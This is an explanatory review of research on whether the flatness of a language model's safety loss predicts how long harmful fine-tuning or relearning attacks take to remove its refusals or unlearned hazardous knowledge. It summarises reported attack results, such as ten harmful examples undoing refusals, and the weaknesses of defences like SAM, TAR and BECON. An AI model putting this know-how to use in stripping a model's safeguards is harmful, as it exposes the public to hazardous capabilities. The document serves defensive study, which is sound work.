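# Does the sharpness of a language model's safety loss predict how well it resists harmful fine-tuning?

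## What would it mean for sharpness to predict resistance?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a language model's safeguards, on purpose or by accident. It is a risk for developers who publish a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can download and train them, and for companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, and several try to leave the model in a flat region of its loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference. In theory, an attacker then needs more training to remove the safeguards. If that is right, a developer could measure the model's sharpness, the opposite of flatness, before release and roughly estimate its resistance. The alternative is to attack the model in every way an outsider might, which is slow and never complete.

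### How safeguards go in, and how they come out

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. Each training step computes the loss on a small batch and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, which teaches it some things they don't want it to repeat. They then train it to refuse harmful requests. The simplest method pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to make those refusals likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the other common method, rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that a company that then fine-tunes the model for a customer does not usually repeat the safety training.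 Repeating it for every request is expensive and may degrade the customization the customer paid for.

A model that refuses harmful requests may still contain dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The developer chooses a "forget" set and a "retain" set, then trains the model to minimise forget loss + λ × retain loss. The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set, the retain loss is low when the model is still useful, and λ sets the balance between them. A common test is WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where the aim is a low score after unlearning.

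Fine-tuning can quickly remove both kinds of safeguard. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on ten harmful examples. Five training steps raised the share of test requests whose answers received the worst harmfulness grade from 0.3% to 50.0%. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than twenty cents. Even without bad intentions, one pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the Llama model's share from 0.3% to 16.1%.

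The equivalent for unlearning is a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model to restore the removed knowledge. Fan and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation, a widely used unlearning method, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Its WMDP accuracy was then 26%, about what guessing would give. One pass over 20 examples from the forget set raised it to 43%, and one pass over 60 raised it to 63%. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), attackers have broken leading unlearning methods with as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge.

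Defences have improved on this, though by less than their first evaluations suggested. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defence held on one model, which was less capable from the start. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defences, and searched for the best settings for each attack. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same kind of scale while lowering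 the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

### Steps to break

Researchers usually express resistance in training steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives an early definition, in which the defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold on it, and the attacker has a budget of steps. Resistance is strong if no amount of training takes the model over the threshold, and weak if training does so only after some number of steps. That number is called the steps to break, and the defender tries to make it larger than the attacker's budget. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write it as a hitting time, which is the first step at which the attacker's expected loss on the harmful data falls to a chosen level ε, or infinity if it never does.

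Experiments can't run indefinitely, so they stop at a limit. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes relearning tests in which the attacker trains for at most 510 steps and succeeds when the model passes 60% on the biology part of WMDP. A model still under 60% at the end is recorded as 510, which shows only that the attack would need more than 510 steps. At the lowest learning rate, this happened to a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, which had climbed to 55.8%, and to one treated with TAR, a method that trains against simulated attacks, which had reached only 30.7%. The RMU model was probably close to breaking and the TAR model probably was not, but both are recorded as 510.

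Averaging makes this harder to see. For another unlearning method, at a higher learning rate, the same tests give a mean of 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248 over three runs. Those figures are consistent with two runs that broke near step 80 and one that reached the limit without breaking, in which case the true mean is higher by an unknown amount. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they use methods that treat those patients' survival times as lower bounds. Any correlation between sharpness and steps to break needs a similar method.

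The number of steps needed to break a model also depends on the attacker's learning rate. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to more than 60% of test questions after 293 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but after only 40 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The TAR model that survived all 510 steps at the lowest rate broke after about 126 when the rate was five times higher. Comparing models fairly therefore means attacking each one over the same range of learning rates and using its worst result.

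The attacker wants a model that still works. Rosati and colleagues also stop a run when the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text) doubles, and they count that as a win for the defender. So a small number of steps in their results can mean that fine-tuning ruined the model instead of breaking its safeguard.

Some studies fix the attack and report the harm score at the end. This takes less compute and is a reasonable measure of durability, but a longer attack might have reversed the ranking of the models. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recorded 21 checkpoints per run.

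Predicting resistance would have modest practical value. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at most. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A good predictor of the number of steps needed to break a model would therefore mostly rank models within a range that a determined attacker can afford. It would be more useful against accidental damage, where nobody is trying to remove the model's safeguards.

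### Sharpness

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss could be either w² or 100w². Both losses are zero at w = 0, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises the first to 0.01 and the second to 1, so the second is sharper. Real models have billions of weights, so how much the loss rises depends on the direction and distance of the move, and there are several ways to reduce this to one number.

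Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours weights around which the loss rises slowly. At each step it estimates which small weight change would raise the loss most, then updates the model to lower the loss at that nearby point instead of at the current weights.

Researchers first used SAM to help models generalise to new data. Fan and colleagues saw that it could also defend against relearning. If relearning means pushing the forget loss back up, then SAM's search for the nearby weights with the highest forget loss is a crude relearning attack, and SAM trains the model to withstand it. However, SAM only simulates attacks that move the weights a short distance, and real attackers don't have that limit.

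### Three losses, two meanings of "flat"

Whether flatness is desirable depends on which loss is flat. The refusal loss is the model's loss on refusing harmful requests. The harmful loss is its loss on giving harmful answers, which the attacker trains the model to reduce. Huang and colleagues tracked both in a Llama-2-7B model that they had trained to refuse. The refusal loss ended up higher when they mixed more harmful data into a later round of fine-tuning. As training on harmful data continued, the harmful loss fell, both on the training examples and on harmful examples the model had never seen.

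| Loss | In a safe model | During an attack | What the defender wants nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal loss | Low | Rises | No rise |
| Forget loss | Low | Rises | No rise |
| Harmful loss | High | Falls | No fall |

Unlearning methods define the forget loss so that a low value means the data has been forgotten. The ordinary prediction loss on the same data is high after unlearning and falls during relearning, as the harmful loss does. Fan and colleagues apply SAM to the forget loss but illustrate the resulting flatness with plots of the prediction loss. The two losses have different surfaces, so flatness in one does not establish flatness in the other.

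For the refusal and forget losses, "flat" should mean that the loss is low and stays low when the weights move. For the harmful loss, it should mean a plateau, where the loss is high and stays high. Zloczower and colleagues describe such a plateau, on which an attack makes little progress until it reaches a steeper region and the harmful loss drops. They offer this as one possible mechanism and do not claim that every defence of this type works that way.

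The parabolas above don't describe the plateau well. At the bottom of a valley, the slope is zero, so only the curvature matters. A safe model is not at the bottom of the harmful loss, so the slope matters too. A loss that falls in a straight line has no curvature, so it would be perfectly flat by a measure based on curvature, but the attacker would make progress at every step.

Flatness in one loss also doesn't guarantee flatness in another. The attacker follows the slope of the harmful loss, so the shape of the refusal loss matters only along that path. The refusal loss could be flat in almost every other direction and still be steep along it. Huang and colleagues would count a defence as successful if the model learns the attacker's examples but still refuses other harmful requests, or if it cannot learn the examples at all. In the first case the refusal loss has to stay low, and in the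 second the harmful loss has to stay high. They knew of no defence that had achieved the first.

### Three claims about flatness

Three claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that flatness-seeking training helps, that measured flatness correlates with durability, and that flatness causes durability.

An experimenter can test whether flatness-seeking training helps by training the same model with and without a method such as SAM, checking that the two versions are equally capable and equally safe at release, and then fine-tuning both on harmful data across a range of learning rates. This doesn't require measuring sharpness. But if the version trained with SAM resists better, that is only weak evidence about why, because SAM changes more about a model than its sharpness.

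Testing whether measured flatness goes with durability requires measuring the sharpness of a named loss on many models, and counting the steps a common attack takes to break each one. The correlation should hold among different models with the same defence, and also among different defences on the same model. Pooling all the results could mislead, because if defended models are both flatter and slower to break than undefended ones, a correlation will appear even if sharpness ranks the defended models no better than chance. Sharpness should also predict durability better than simpler measures do, such as the model's score at release, though that score may be a weak predictor. Among nine treated versions of a Llama model in the relearning tests of Rosati and colleagues, the one with the lowest starting accuracy, 20.4%, recovered fastest at the lowest learning rate. A reliable correlation would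 be enough for a developer who only wants a forecast.

A developer who wants to improve a model by flattening its loss needs flatness to cause resistance, not just correlate with it. A toy example from the hitting-time paper by Rosati and colleagues shows how resistance can change while sharpness stays the same. Their model has one weight, θ, and the attacker's loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the harmful target. With a learning rate of 0.1, their formula gives 12 steps to bring the loss down to a threshold of 0.01 from a starting loss of 0.125, and 19 steps from a starting loss of 0.5. The curvature is the same everywhere, so the extra resistance comes entirely from the higher starting loss. If a defence both flattened the harmful loss and raised it, the added resistance could likewise come entirely from the higher loss but be wrongly attributed to the flattening.

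To test whether sharpness causes resistance, we need to change the sharpness without changing the model's behaviour, then see whether the number of steps to break the model changes as predicted. This is possible through reparametrization, which changes the weights in ways that cancel out and leave every output the same. The same paper rescales the attention weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in this way, leaving its knowledge and answers at release unchanged, and the median number of steps to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions rises from 125 to 225. This is the right kind of intervention, but rescaling changes slopes as well as curvature, so it does not by itself show that sharpness is the cause. Even the direction of the effect is in dispute. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues argue that simply flattening a loss is unlikely to slow an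 attacker, because a flatter loss tolerates a higher learning rate.

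## How is the sharpness of a safety loss measured?

Researchers need a number for sharpness to test whether flatness correlates with durability or causes it. Some compute one from the second derivatives of the loss at the model's current weights. Others shift the weights and record how much the loss changes. The two approaches give closely related results at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss. But a safe model is not at the bottom of its harmful loss, so which of two models looks flatter can depend on the measure used.

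### Curvature from the Hessian

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is a square table of second derivatives, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Together they approximate the loss after a small change δ in the weights:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The middle term is the effect of slope, and the last term is the effect of curvature. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the average curvature multiplied by the number of weights.

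The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) presents a software library that never builds the Hessian and uses only its product Hv with a chosen vector v. That product is the gradient of a single number, g·v, where g is the gradient of the loss, so computing it takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

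Power iteration uses these products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random v, computes Hv, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round stretches v most along the direction of strongest curvature, so v turns towards that direction and the amount of stretching settles at the eigenvalue. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so this is also the largest eigenvalue. Away from a minimum it may be negative, so anyone who applies power iteration to the harmful loss of a safe model has to check the sign.

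Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace by computing vᵀHv for many vectors v of random +1s and −1s and averaging the results. Suppose H has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and so trace 4. The vector (1, 1) gives 6 and the vector (1, −1) gives 2, which average to 4. The off-diagonal entries cancel in the average, leaving the sum of the diagonal. *PyHessian* uses this method, and so does *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), which uses 100 random vectors. Away from a minimum, positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the trace, so a trace near zero can mean either that the loss is flat or that it bends strongly upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

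Yao and colleagues warn that in a network with millions of weights, the top few eigenvalues may give little information about the surface as a whole. Their library therefore also estimates the full distribution of eigenvalues, though papers on harmful fine-tuning usually use a single number.

### The Fisher matrix as a stand-in

Two recent safety papers replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which requires only gradients. It is the average of the matrix ggᵀ over many prompts, where g is the gradient of the loss on an answer sampled from the model's own predictions for each prompt. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that for the usual language-model loss, this average equals the Hessian minus one term, which they treat as negligible.

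In their experiments, however, they use the harmful answers in their dataset instead of sampling, because this is simpler to compute. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a dataset of refusals. Both approaches compute the empirical Fisher, which can be a poor guide to curvature.

The empirical Fisher can badly misestimate curvature, even in a model with a single weight w. Suppose the model gives a certain answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The loss on that answer is −log p, which has slope −(1 − p) and curvature p(1 − p). The true Fisher equals the curvature, but the empirical Fisher is the squared slope, (1 − p)². If the answer is harmful and the model is safe, with p = 0.01, the curvature is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.98, which is 99 times too large. If the answer is a refusal and p = 0.99, the curvature is again 0.0099, but the empirical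 Fisher is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. In this example, both errors grow as the model becomes safer.

Guo and colleagues measure the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher for each weight matrix in each layer, using 100 safety prompts with refusals as the target answers. After extra safety training, the eigenvalues were about 100 times lower across most of the network, which they describe as a flatter safety geometry. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the eigenvalue for one matrix in the last layer by a factor of 11.2. Both changes may mostly reflect how confidently the model refuses. Safety training makes refusals more likely, which shrinks the gradients on refusals, and the Fisher depends on the squares of those gradients. Gradients ten times smaller would account for the whole drop, and gradients about 3.3 times larger would account for the later rise.

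Their figures on the shape of the spectrum are less open to this objection, because the overall size of the gradients cancels out. In the baseline model, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. The curvature of the refusal loss, or at least its Fisher proxy, seems to be concentrated in fewer directions.

Nguyen and colleagues simplify the measurement further for their defence, BECON. They split a batch of harmful examples into groups and compute the squared length of each group's average gradient. Up to a constant, the largest of these values is a lower bound on the top eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, and the smallest is an upper bound on its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This requires little enough computation to use at every training step. But a bound can change when the eigenvalue does not, and a squared gradient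 length is again a measure of slope.

### Moving the weights

The other approach doesn't need second derivatives. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any weight change of limited length can cause:

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and ρ is the radius of the ball being searched. The true maximum is hard to find, so it is usually approximated. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) climb the loss in repeated steps, pulling the weights back into the ball whenever they leave it. They find that 20 steps are usually enough for the image and text classifiers they study. SAM takes a single step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient.

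Average-case sharpness replaces the maximum with a mean. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight and averages the change in loss over many draws. For small ρ the result is approximately ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian. The effects of the slope cancel on average because the noise vectors δ and −δ are equally likely.

The two formulas use ρ for different distances. It is the length of the whole change in the worst-case formula and the typical change to each weight in the average-case formula. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 for SAM, where it is a total length. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a result for noise of 0.01 per weight. In a model with seven billion weights, that noise has a total length of about 840, which is more than 80,000 times the length Fan and colleagues used.

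A fixed distance also treats large and small weights alike, although a change of 0.01 is trivial for a weight of 10 and drastic for a weight of 0.001. Adaptive sharpness divides each weight's change by the size of that weight before computing the length, so large weights may move further. This scaling also keeps the measure the same under some changes to the weights that don't affect the model's behaviour. A coarser version uses one scale for each layer.

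Adaptive sharpness does not correct for confidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues take a linear classifier that gets every training example right and multiply all its weights by a constant greater than one. Its classifications stay the same, but its loss and adaptive sharpness both shrink towards zero. A language model that refuses every harmful request could likewise look flatter just by refusing with more certainty. They correct for this by rescaling the model's raw output scores to a standard spread before computing the loss.

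### When sharpness is really slope

The one-step worst-case measure moves the weights by ρ in the direction of the gradient, so δ = ρg/‖g‖. Putting this into the approximation for the loss gives

rise ≈ ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²c

where c is the curvature along the gradient. The first term shrinks in proportion to ρ and the second in proportion to ρ², so for a small radius the measure is essentially ρ times the length of the gradient. Taking more steps to find the true maximum doesn't help. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that for a small radius the true maximum depends on the largest eigenvalue if the model is at a minimum, and on the length of the gradient if it isn't.

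A loss that changes in a straight line with slope 2 can be sharper than a loss at the bottom of a bowl with curvature 100. At radius ρ = 0.01, the worst-case rise is 0.02 for the line and 0.005 for the bowl, so the line is four times as sharp even though it has no curvature. The two are equally sharp at ρ = 0.04, and the bowl is sharper at larger radii. A paper that reports the sharpness of a harmful loss at one small radius has therefore measured how steep the loss is at the released weights.

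*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a defence for companies that sell fine-tuning, defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as its current value minus its lowest value within distance ρ, because an attacker wants to lower that loss. It approximates the lowest value with one normalised gradient step, which again gives ρ‖g‖ to first order, where g is the gradient. The BECON paper, which shares several authors with *Antibody*, gives this derivation and calls the resulting training term a plateau loss, which is a better name than sharpness. A short gradient means that the attacker's first step lowers the harmful loss only a little, but it isn't evidence about curvature or about the loss further away than ρ.

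This problem also affects the refusal and forget losses, but less severely. At the minimum of unlearning's combined objective, the gradient of the forget loss is equal and opposite to λ times the gradient of the retain loss, and both are generally nonzero. Fan and colleagues derive the same first-order expression, ρ‖g‖, for SAM on the forget loss, so SAM most directly penalises slope, though they argue that it reduces curvature.

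Once the gradient is known, separating the slope from the curvature takes two more evaluations of the loss. The "rise" is the increase in loss a distance ρ up the gradient, and the "drop" is the decrease in loss the same distance down it. The slope is approximately (rise + drop)/(2ρ), and the curvature along the gradient is approximately (rise − drop)/ρ².

### Two models that swap places

The measures can disagree even at an exact minimum, where the slope is zero. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 weights and are at a minimum of their refusal loss. Model A has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the other 999, while model B has curvature 1 in every direction.

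| Measure | Model A | Model B | Sharper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 | A |
| Worst-case rise, total length 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | A |
| Trace | 100 | 1,000 | B |
| Average-case rise, noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.5 | 5 | B |

Whether model A or model B loses its safeguards first depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Suppose the safeguard fails when the refusal loss has risen by 0.5. Model B fails once its weights have moved a distance of 1 in any direction. Model A fails after a distance of only 0.1 along its steep direction, so an attack that finds that direction breaks A first. If the movement avoids that direction completely, model A never fails. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions overlaps only slightly with the steep one, so random drift would typically have to move model A's weights a distance of about 3 to break it, and would therefore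 break B first.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar in trained models. Across 200 very simple networks trained on the same regression task, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, both scaled to the size of the weights, could even move in opposite directions. In a language model, the most relevant measure may be the curvature along the direction that an attack follows. A Hessian-vector product gives the curvature along any chosen direction, but an attack's direction depends on the attacker's data and method.

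The trace also grows with the number of weights, so a larger model tends to score as sharper on average-case measures even if its typical curvature is the same. For a similar reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare sharpness only among models with the same architecture, measured on the same data. Using sharpness to rank a Llama model against a Qwen model ignores that restriction and needs justification.

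### What surface plots can show

Many papers show flatness by plotting the loss at w + x·r₁ + y·r₂ as a surface over x and y, where w is the model's weights and r₁ and r₂ are two chosen directions. Fan and colleagues use two random Gaussian directions. Their plot for ordinary unlearning has a sharp feature at the centre, while the plots for SAM and four other smoothing methods look much flatter.

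A plot along two random directions out of seven billion gives a reasonable picture of average-case sharpness, because the loss tends to change in similar ways along different random directions in a very large space. Yao and colleagues caution that it is hard to draw conclusions from such plots even for a model with millions of weights, but Chen and colleagues found nearly identical curves along different random directions. In a formal test on Qwen2.5-7B, they also concluded with 99% confidence that noise of 0.01 per weight leaves the model's safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. Forty-four random directions without a failure are enough to support such a claim. The VISAGE score turns similar measurements into a number.

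But a fine-tuning attack does not move the model in a random direction. In a space of seven billion dimensions, moving one unit in a random direction typically moves the model only about 1/84,000 of a unit along any direction fixed in advance. The safety loss could therefore rise steeply along the direction an attacker needs, and the rise would not appear in the plot or in thousands of plots like it.

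Chen and colleagues searched for the direction of weight change that did the most damage, using changes of the same length as their random ones. In all three model families they studied, every capability had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted. They then plotted scores along the line from the original Qwen model to fine-tuned versions of it. The curve towards a version trained on data similar to the original data looked like the random ones. The safety score collapsed quickly along the line towards a version trained for ten steps on harmful data, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Plots like these show much more about an attack than random ones do, but they can only be drawn after the attack, so they can't be used to forecast it.

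The choice of what to plot on the vertical axis matters as much as the choice of directions. Chen and colleagues find wide, flat basins when they score each answer as pass or fail, but a smooth, continuous surface when they use likelihoods. For example, if the probability of a refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.6, a model that always gives its most likely answer still refuses, so its refusal rate doesn't change. The refusal loss, however, rises from 0.01 to 0.51.

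### What a paper has to report

Sharpness figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers state the loss, the data, the radius, the norm and which weights could be changed.

The data matter because a defence may flatten the loss only around the examples it trained on. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON may protect less well against harmful behaviour unlike its training data, and measuring sharpness on that same data would not reveal the weakness. The amount of data also varies. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), on image recognition, computes Hessian eigenvalues on 50% of the data in one set of experiments and 10% in another to save computation, but keeps the same random subset across runs. Batch size also affects worst-case measures, because finding the worst weight change separately for each small batch and averaging the results gives a number at least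 as high as finding one worst change for all the data.

The norm defines what counts as a small change. The ordinary (Euclidean) norm limits the total length of the change to ρ. The maximum norm lets every weight move by up to ρ, which in a model with seven billion weights allows a total length about 84,000 times greater. Researchers can combine these options in many ways, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 12 definitions of sharpness. With so many definitions, one may well correlate with durability by chance, so a convincing test would fix the definition before looking at the attack results.

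The last choice is whether to change all the weights or only those of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) applies its adversarial weight changes only through adapters, in models that match images with text. A loss can be flat in every direction open to a small adapter and steep in others, so this method can miss steep directions that an attacker with the full weights could use. The paper is also inconsistent about the largest Hessian eigenvalue of one model, which is 3.3 × 10⁴ in the table and 3.3 × 10³ in the text.

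Among the safety papers, Guo and colleagues come closest to a full report. They name the loss, the number of prompts and the weight matrices, and they repeat the last-layer comparison with five random seeds to get confidence intervals, although they measure the empirical Fisher. Chen and colleagues give plots and a statistical bound on the share of safe directions. Fan and colleagues support their claims about flatness only with plots, and when they compare three versions of the unlearning method RMU, they call one surface "slightly smoother" than another without giving a number. BECON's training objective includes explicit terms for slope and curvature, but its main results are harm scores and accuracies, which don't measure how much the training changed the curvature.

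## Why would a flat loss slow an attacker, and when would it help one?

A flat loss could slow an attacker because the weights might have to move further before the safeguard fails, or because the gradients might be smaller. But optimisation theory also gives a reason to expect faster training on a flat loss than on a sharp one. Which argument applies depends mostly on which loss is flat and whether the attacker can change the learning rate.

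### How far the weights must move

Take a model at a minimum of its refusal loss, where the slope is zero, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Moving the weights a distance d raises the loss by at most ½λd², so raising it by τ takes a move of at least

d = √(2τ/λ)

Suppose refusals fail once the loss has risen by τ = 2. The weights must then move a distance of at least 0.2 in the sharper model (λ = 100) and at least 0.4 in the flatter one (λ = 25). If each update has length 0.01, the attack needs at least 20 steps against the sharper model and at least 40 against the flatter one. Reducing the curvature to a quarter therefore doubles the minimum number of steps. An attacker can bring the minimum back to 20 by doubling the learning rate, which doubles the length of each update.

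Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the quadratic formula for behaviours such as refusal in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assuming that the released model already gives exactly the distribution of answers its developers wanted. A small weight change δ then raises the loss by ½δᵀFδ, where F is the true Fisher matrix, plus an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved. Because of that error, a curvature of 25 at release guarantees that an attacker must move the weights at least 0.4 only if the curvature stays at or below 25 over that whole distance.

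A defence that flattens the loss only in a small neighbourhood may do little to slow an attacker, because a single fine-tuning step can leave that neighbourhood. Fan and colleagues used a SAM radius of 0.01. Many attacks use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. With seven billion weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that step has a length of about 0.08, eight times the radius.

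The attacker can double the learning rate only if training still works at the higher rate. That depends on the curvature of the harmful loss, which the attacker is minimising, and on how far the weights can move before the model stops being useful, but not on the refusal loss. A defence that flattened only the refusal loss could therefore still slow an attacker already training at the highest workable rate, while flattening every loss might let that attacker go faster.

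In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues consider a different distance, from the released weights to weights that perform well on the harmful task. They doubt that a defender can increase it much, because pretrained weights are usually close to a good solution for a new task and attempts to move them farther away have not worked.

### How much slope there is to follow

A plateau in the harmful loss slows an attacker because the gradient there is small. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient, and lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If the gradient is ten times smaller, each step moves the weights a tenth as far and the loss falls a tenth as much per unit of distance, so progress is a hundred times slower. Adam largely avoids the shorter steps because it rescales its updates to about the same length, so the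 same plateau slows the attack only about tenfold.

Nguyen and colleagues built Antibody on this idea, and the defence Booster has a similar aim. In the BECON paper, Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove a lower bound on the harmful loss still left to remove after t steps. For most usable learning rates it has the form

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × starting loss − a weighted sum of ‖g‖² over the steps taken

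Both losses are measured from the minimum. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and the bound is high when κ is large and the gradients stay small. A defender needs a lower bound to limit how fast an attack can be, but earlier work on condition numbers relied on an upper bound, which only limits how slow it can be.

The theorem assumes that the loss is a bowl, with positive curvature in every direction, and that the attacker computes each gradient on the whole dataset. In a bowl, the slope never gets steeper as training descends at a stable learning rate. These assumptions therefore rule out the plateau that Zloczower and colleagues describe, which ends in a steeper region. The minimum of a bowl is also far from any plateau. For example, if the harmful loss is 2 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.1, the minimum is at least 20 units away. In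 a real network, the loss could drop steeply just past the edge of the flat region, and BECON flattens the loss only around the weights it trains.

BECON's training objective has one term for the plateau and another meant to raise the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues tested the two terms separately on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning each version of the model on 200 harmful examples and 800 from one of three ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

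| Safety training | Film reviews | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| With condition-number term | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| With plateau term | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| With both | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The paper's main comparison uses only the maths problems, where the plateau term accounts for most of the effect. The paper reports 10.4 for the plateau term alone in this comparison, but 8.9 in an appendix. On the other two tasks, the condition-number term alone does slightly better than the plateau term alone, and on news topics adding the plateau term makes no difference. But the results can't cleanly separate the effects of slope and curvature, because the condition-number term also works by changing squared gradient lengths.

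That term is supposed to make the harmful loss sharper in its direction of greatest curvature. In one adapter module of a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the largest curvature rose during BECON's training while the smallest fell. The defence can therefore make the harmful loss flatter when sharpness is measured by slope, but sharper when it is measured by the largest eigenvalue.

Nguyen and colleagues also let the attacker train on harmful data alone and vary the settings. After five passes over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, BECON's harm score was 1.0%. It rose to 34.3% with five times the learning rate and to 27.5% with four times as many passes. With ten times the learning rate it was 47.9%, and with ten times as many passes it was 50.2%. To a good approximation, the harm score depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so an attacker could make up for a lower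 learning rate with more steps, or the reverse. The sweeps include no undefended model, so it is hard to say how much of the delay at low settings came from the defence.

### Why a sharp loss might be harder to train on

Suppose the harmful loss is ½λw², where w is the distance from the attacker's target. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. The table shows how many steps it takes to reduce w to at most a tenth of its starting value.

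| Learning rate | Curvature 100 | Curvature 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.03 | Never | 2 |
| 0.04 | Never | 1 |

At the lowest learning rate, training takes four times as long on the flat loss as on the sharp one. At the two highest rates, training on the flat loss nearly finishes right away, while on the sharp loss each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. An attacker who picks the best rate for each model needs only one step on either loss.

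Optimisation theory generalises this with the smoothness constant L. It is the smallest number for which

‖∇ℒ(x) − ∇ℒ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of weight settings x and y, where ∇ℒ is the gradient of the loss. L is at least as large as the strongest curvature anywhere on the surface. Gradient descent is safe at a learning rate of 1/L, and above 2/L it can diverge, so a larger L forces a cautious attacker to take smaller steps.

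Rosati and colleagues use two standard results. If D is the distance from the released weights to the point where training ends up, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most ε within (LD)²/ε² steps. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, though possibly flat in places), Yurii Nesterov's faster method brings the loss within ε of its minimum in at most √(2LD²/ε) − 1 steps. With D = 1 and ε = 0.01, Nesterov's method needs at most 70 steps when L = 25 and 141 when L = 100.

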